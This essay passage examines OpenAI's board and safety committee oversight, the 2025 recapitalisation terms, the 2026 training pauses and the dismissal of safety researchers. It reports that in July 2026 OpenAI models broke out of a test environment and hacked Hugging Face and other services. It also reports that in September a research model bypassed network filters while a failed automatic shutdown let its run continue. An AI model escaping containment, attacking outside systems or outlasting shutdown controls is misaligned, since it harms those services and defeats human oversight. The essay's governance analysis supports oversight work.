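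At first, it was unclear how much the committee's four members could do alone. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) said the committee would oversee launches "along with the full board", which included Altman. That left open what would happen if the committee wanted to delay a launch and the other directors did not.

Company leaders brief the committee on the safety evaluations of major models, and the committee also has regular contact with safety and security staff. Leaders could still misinform the committee, as Altman allegedly did when he misreported the GPT-4 approvals to the old board. Contact with staff is an improvement because members can ask the reviewers themselves. OpenAI wrote that the committee had examined the safety results for its o1 model, but did not mention any changes the committee had requested.

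In an Associated Press (AP) interview that Fortune (2025) published, Kolter said the committee's remit ranges from chatbots that harm people's mental health to models that could help someone build a weapon of mass destruction. He declined to say whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one, because its proceedings are confidential. Confidentiality may let staff speak more freely, and attackers learn less about a model's flaws, but it also prevents outsiders from knowing whether the committee quietly improves models or approves everything. Outsiders could learn much of this from an annual count of delays and required changes, which would not expose any details.

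### The recapitalisation and the states' conditions

OpenAI's original restructuring plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, began a review on 9 October 2024. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in charge after "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and her California counterpart, Rob Bonta.

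This is the best documented case since 2023 of people outside management, in this case state officials, changing a major commercial plan. Jennings had an interest in claiming credit, but OpenAI also cited its discussions with the two offices when it changed course in May 2025. Her office's account mentions no director who objected to the original plan, under which the nonprofit board would have given up its most important power.

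OpenAI completed its recapitalisation in October 2025. Its business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must also pursue a stated public purpose. The nonprofit holds a special class of shares in the company, called Class N. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the nonprofit board alone appoints the company's directors, and can remove them, as long as the nonprofit keeps these shares. The company needs the nonprofit's written approval to change its mission, sell its material assets or, with some exceptions, issue shares that carry a vote on directors.

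Neither state's list of conditions gives the nonprofit a direct vote on the chief executive. In 2023 its directors could dismiss the chief executive with a single written consent. To do so now against the wishes of the company's board, they would first have to replace enough of that board's members with people who agreed.

In practice the two boards may not be very independent of each other, because they can share most of their members. The states required that within a year at least two directors, including the chair of the safety committee, serve only on the nonprofit board. If the nonprofit had eight directors, the other six could sit on both boards. Those six would know much more about the business than Toner and McCauley did, but as nonprofit directors they would be supervising decisions they had already made as company directors. California also required annual training for shared directors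 on their separate duties, which the company's chief compliance officer helps provide.

On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. This removes one reason to hesitate over an expensive delay, the fear that investors would sue. But someone first has to recognise that a decision is about safety. By Taylor and Summers's account, few people at OpenAI would have seen the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 as a safety decision.

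The memorandum also clarified that the safety committee belongs to the nonprofit and can require safeguards "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. A contract between the nonprofit and the company must give it an effective right of approval over the company's safety decisions. The nonprofit board first granted these powers by unanimous written consent in September 2024, so Altman must have agreed to them. The board could presumably take them back, but it would have to warn California before any material change.

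Two limits remain. First, the committee has explicit power to halt only releases. It also oversees how OpenAI develops models and could presumably require the company to stop a training run as a safeguard, but the memorandum does not state this explicitly. Second, Kolter has no separate right to learn of a problem if managers tell the company's directors nothing about it. He may attend every meeting of the company's board, and he must receive whatever its directors regularly receive and any additional safety information they are given.

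The states could stop the directors from signing away their powers, but could hardly make them use those powers before a risky launch. The nonprofit must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission for the company or a reduction in its own rights. California can hire experts to examine such a deal at the nonprofit's expense, and its officials can meet nonprofit directors twice a year and senior company staff every quarter. As *The end of OpenAI's nonprofit era* points out, both attorneys general reserved the right to go to court, and the memorandum sends disputes to the San Francisco Superior Court. However, the notice requirement does not by itself let California block a deal, and OpenAI does not have to notify either state of a new model.

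Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen, quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. This overlooks the directors' attempt in November 2023, and a confidential committee may have acted without his knowledge. But he was right that the public evidence contained no example of the nonprofit succeeding.

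The recapitalisation also did not remove the outside pressure that had defeated the 2023 board. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's computing but keeps rights to OpenAI's research methods until 2030 or the arrival of artificial general intelligence, whichever comes first. OpenAI also agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

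### Who ordered the training pauses of 2026?

In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. OpenAI immediately stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in its unreleased model Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On 18 August it disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run remained on hold.

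OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that these measures delayed the company's research and estimates that new monitoring would add about 20 per cent to the computing it monitored. The 2023 board never faced the test of forcing such a pause on an unwilling chief executive. A nonprofit board that had done so would have shown that it could constrain its chief executive.

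However, the evidence suggests that management decided to pause training. OpenAI's announcement mentions neither the board nor the safety committee, and Jakub Pachocki, by then the chief scientist, explained the pause to reporters (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on dangerous capabilities, a group of company leaders normally recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects them, and the committee oversees those decisions. The committee may have been consulted or may even have asked for the pause, but nobody has said so publicly.

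The directors may still deserve some credit. The policy required OpenAI to put safeguards in place during development once a model reached the critical threshold, and Forlini reports that this committed the company to pausing. In 2024 OpenAI had promised that the committee would approve its safety framework. If the committee approved this rule, its members influenced the August decision in advance. But the rule would have constrained Altman only if he wanted to continue, and there is no sign that he did.

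The second pause followed an escape on 20 September, when an internal research model that was supposed to be offline found a gap in OpenAI's network filters and contacted an outside chatbot. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* says the company suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

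The explanation again came from the company. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, quotes a statement that training would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and names no director. The failed shutdown also exposed a practical limit on the board, since a board order to stop a run would have depended on the same controls that had just failed. OpenAI has since reported that it can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

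On 28 September OpenAI delayed the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The committee has the power to order such a delay, but Beaumont attributes the concerns to the company's researchers. A good safety procedure may normally work this way, with staff catching a problem before directors need to intervene. The delay does not show what the directors would do if managers disagreed with the researchers.

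Altman himself favoured slowing down. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that he had discussed with staff a voluntary pause, to be coordinated with rival companies. *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026) covers his address to the council on 23 September. OpenAI also faced a Senate investigation into the Hugging Face attack. Because Altman and outside critics were both calling for caution, the same pauses would probably have happened whether the board was strong or weak.

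The Trump administration made a more direct attempt to alter one of OpenAI's releases that year. Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* that the administration asked the company in June to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and to let the government approve access customer by customer.

### The dismissed researchers

Directors can overrule managers on safety only if they hear about problems, and in autumn 2026 a dispute arose over whether OpenAI's staff could still raise them. Around the start of October, the company dismissed three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, a programme manager. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, the research group that OpenAI had asked to audit the incident independently.

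OpenAI accused the three of mishandling sensitive information. According to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026), the company told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct but gave no details, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or the attack. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) quotes the company as saying that it acted after "a thorough investigation".

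The three replied in a four-page letter on 8 October, denying that they had leaked concerns about how well OpenAI could monitor Astra or acted improperly in their dealings with METR. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him, only orally, that he was fired for the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he added. Wang wrote that OpenAI had cited her access to an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting, and its IT staff had not acted on her request to remove it. The Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) summarises their broader accusation that OpenAI put its corporate interests ahead of safety.

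Korbak and Wang both confirm that OpenAI raised how they had handled information or access to it, but they dispute whether they broke a rule and whether that was OpenAI's real reason. Outsiders could settle much of this if they saw the terms OpenAI had agreed with METR and the record of Wang's request to IT. OpenAI may have legal reasons for not discussing individual employees, but without details, outsiders cannot judge whether it treated the three fairly.

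Even if OpenAI was justified in the dismissals, they could leave the board less well informed. Employees saw two people lose their jobs after investigating a serious safety failure, and the letter describes colleagues as "afraid to speak". The safety committee's contact with staff is useful only if staff will tell the committee things their managers would not. It is not publicly known whether the committee heard from any of the three before they left, or whether anyone told it about the dismissals in advance. Kolter could easily have interviewed each of them as a precaution.

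Employees have another route under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is meant to satisfy. Large developers must let staff who work on catastrophic risks report dangers anonymously, and must share those reports with directors at least once a quarter. This is a stronger guarantee than the 2024 hotline because the law names the directors as recipients. But a quarterly report could come too late in a fast-moving incident such as the September escape, which lasted less than three hours.

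OpenAI also broke up the team that assessed catastrophic risks and moved its work on biological and cyber threats into the groups that build the models. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* gives a reasonable case for this, which is that a central team's warnings may be filed without being acted on, while analysts who sit beside the engineers can influence their work. But the change leaves directors without a single group they could ask for an assessment, and it puts the analysts inside the teams whose products they assess.

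Written safety arguments might make up for some of that loss. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document why a major reinforcement learning run is safe before continuing it. If the committee received those documents directly, its members could question the evidence themselves and rely less on management's summary.

### The rejected bid

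The board showed its unity most publicly in February 2025, when the directors unanimously refused a $97.4 billion offer for the nonprofit's assets from a group of investors led by Musk. Taylor said that OpenAI was not for sale.

The board exercised real authority over a very large sum when it refused Musk's bid, and it may well have been right to refuse, because Musk owned a competitor and was suing OpenAI. But Altman had publicly turned the offer down on the day it became known, before the board announced its vote. Independent directors and directors who simply followed Altman would almost certainly both have rejected the bid, so the vote is little evidence of whether the board was independent. Accepting the bid over Altman's objections or negotiating for a higher price would have been much stronger evidence.

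### The planned share listing

OpenAI also plans to sell shares to the public. Altman said in October 2025 that a listing was the company's most likely path, given how much capital it would need.

Listing the company on a stock exchange would not necessarily reduce the nonprofit board's legal authority. New shareholders could not elect the company's directors unless the nonprofit approved shares with that right, and the nonprofit would have to notify California before giving up its sole right to appoint them. The directors might also get better information, because a listed company must publish audited accounts and describe its main risks, and executives who mislead investors can face lawsuits and regulatory action. But these rules are designed to protect investors, so they might not cover a safety problem with no obvious effect on profits.

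A listing's effect on the board's ability to carry through a decision is harder to predict. Staff could sell shares on the market once any initial restrictions ended, so a single decision would be less likely to threaten a payout they were all waiting for, as the 2023 dismissal did. But investors would react to a dismissal or a halted launch within minutes, and every employee who still held shares could see the loss. The rule that directors may consider only the mission on safety matters would help them defend such a decision in court, but it would not prevent the share price from falling or employees from leaving as a result.
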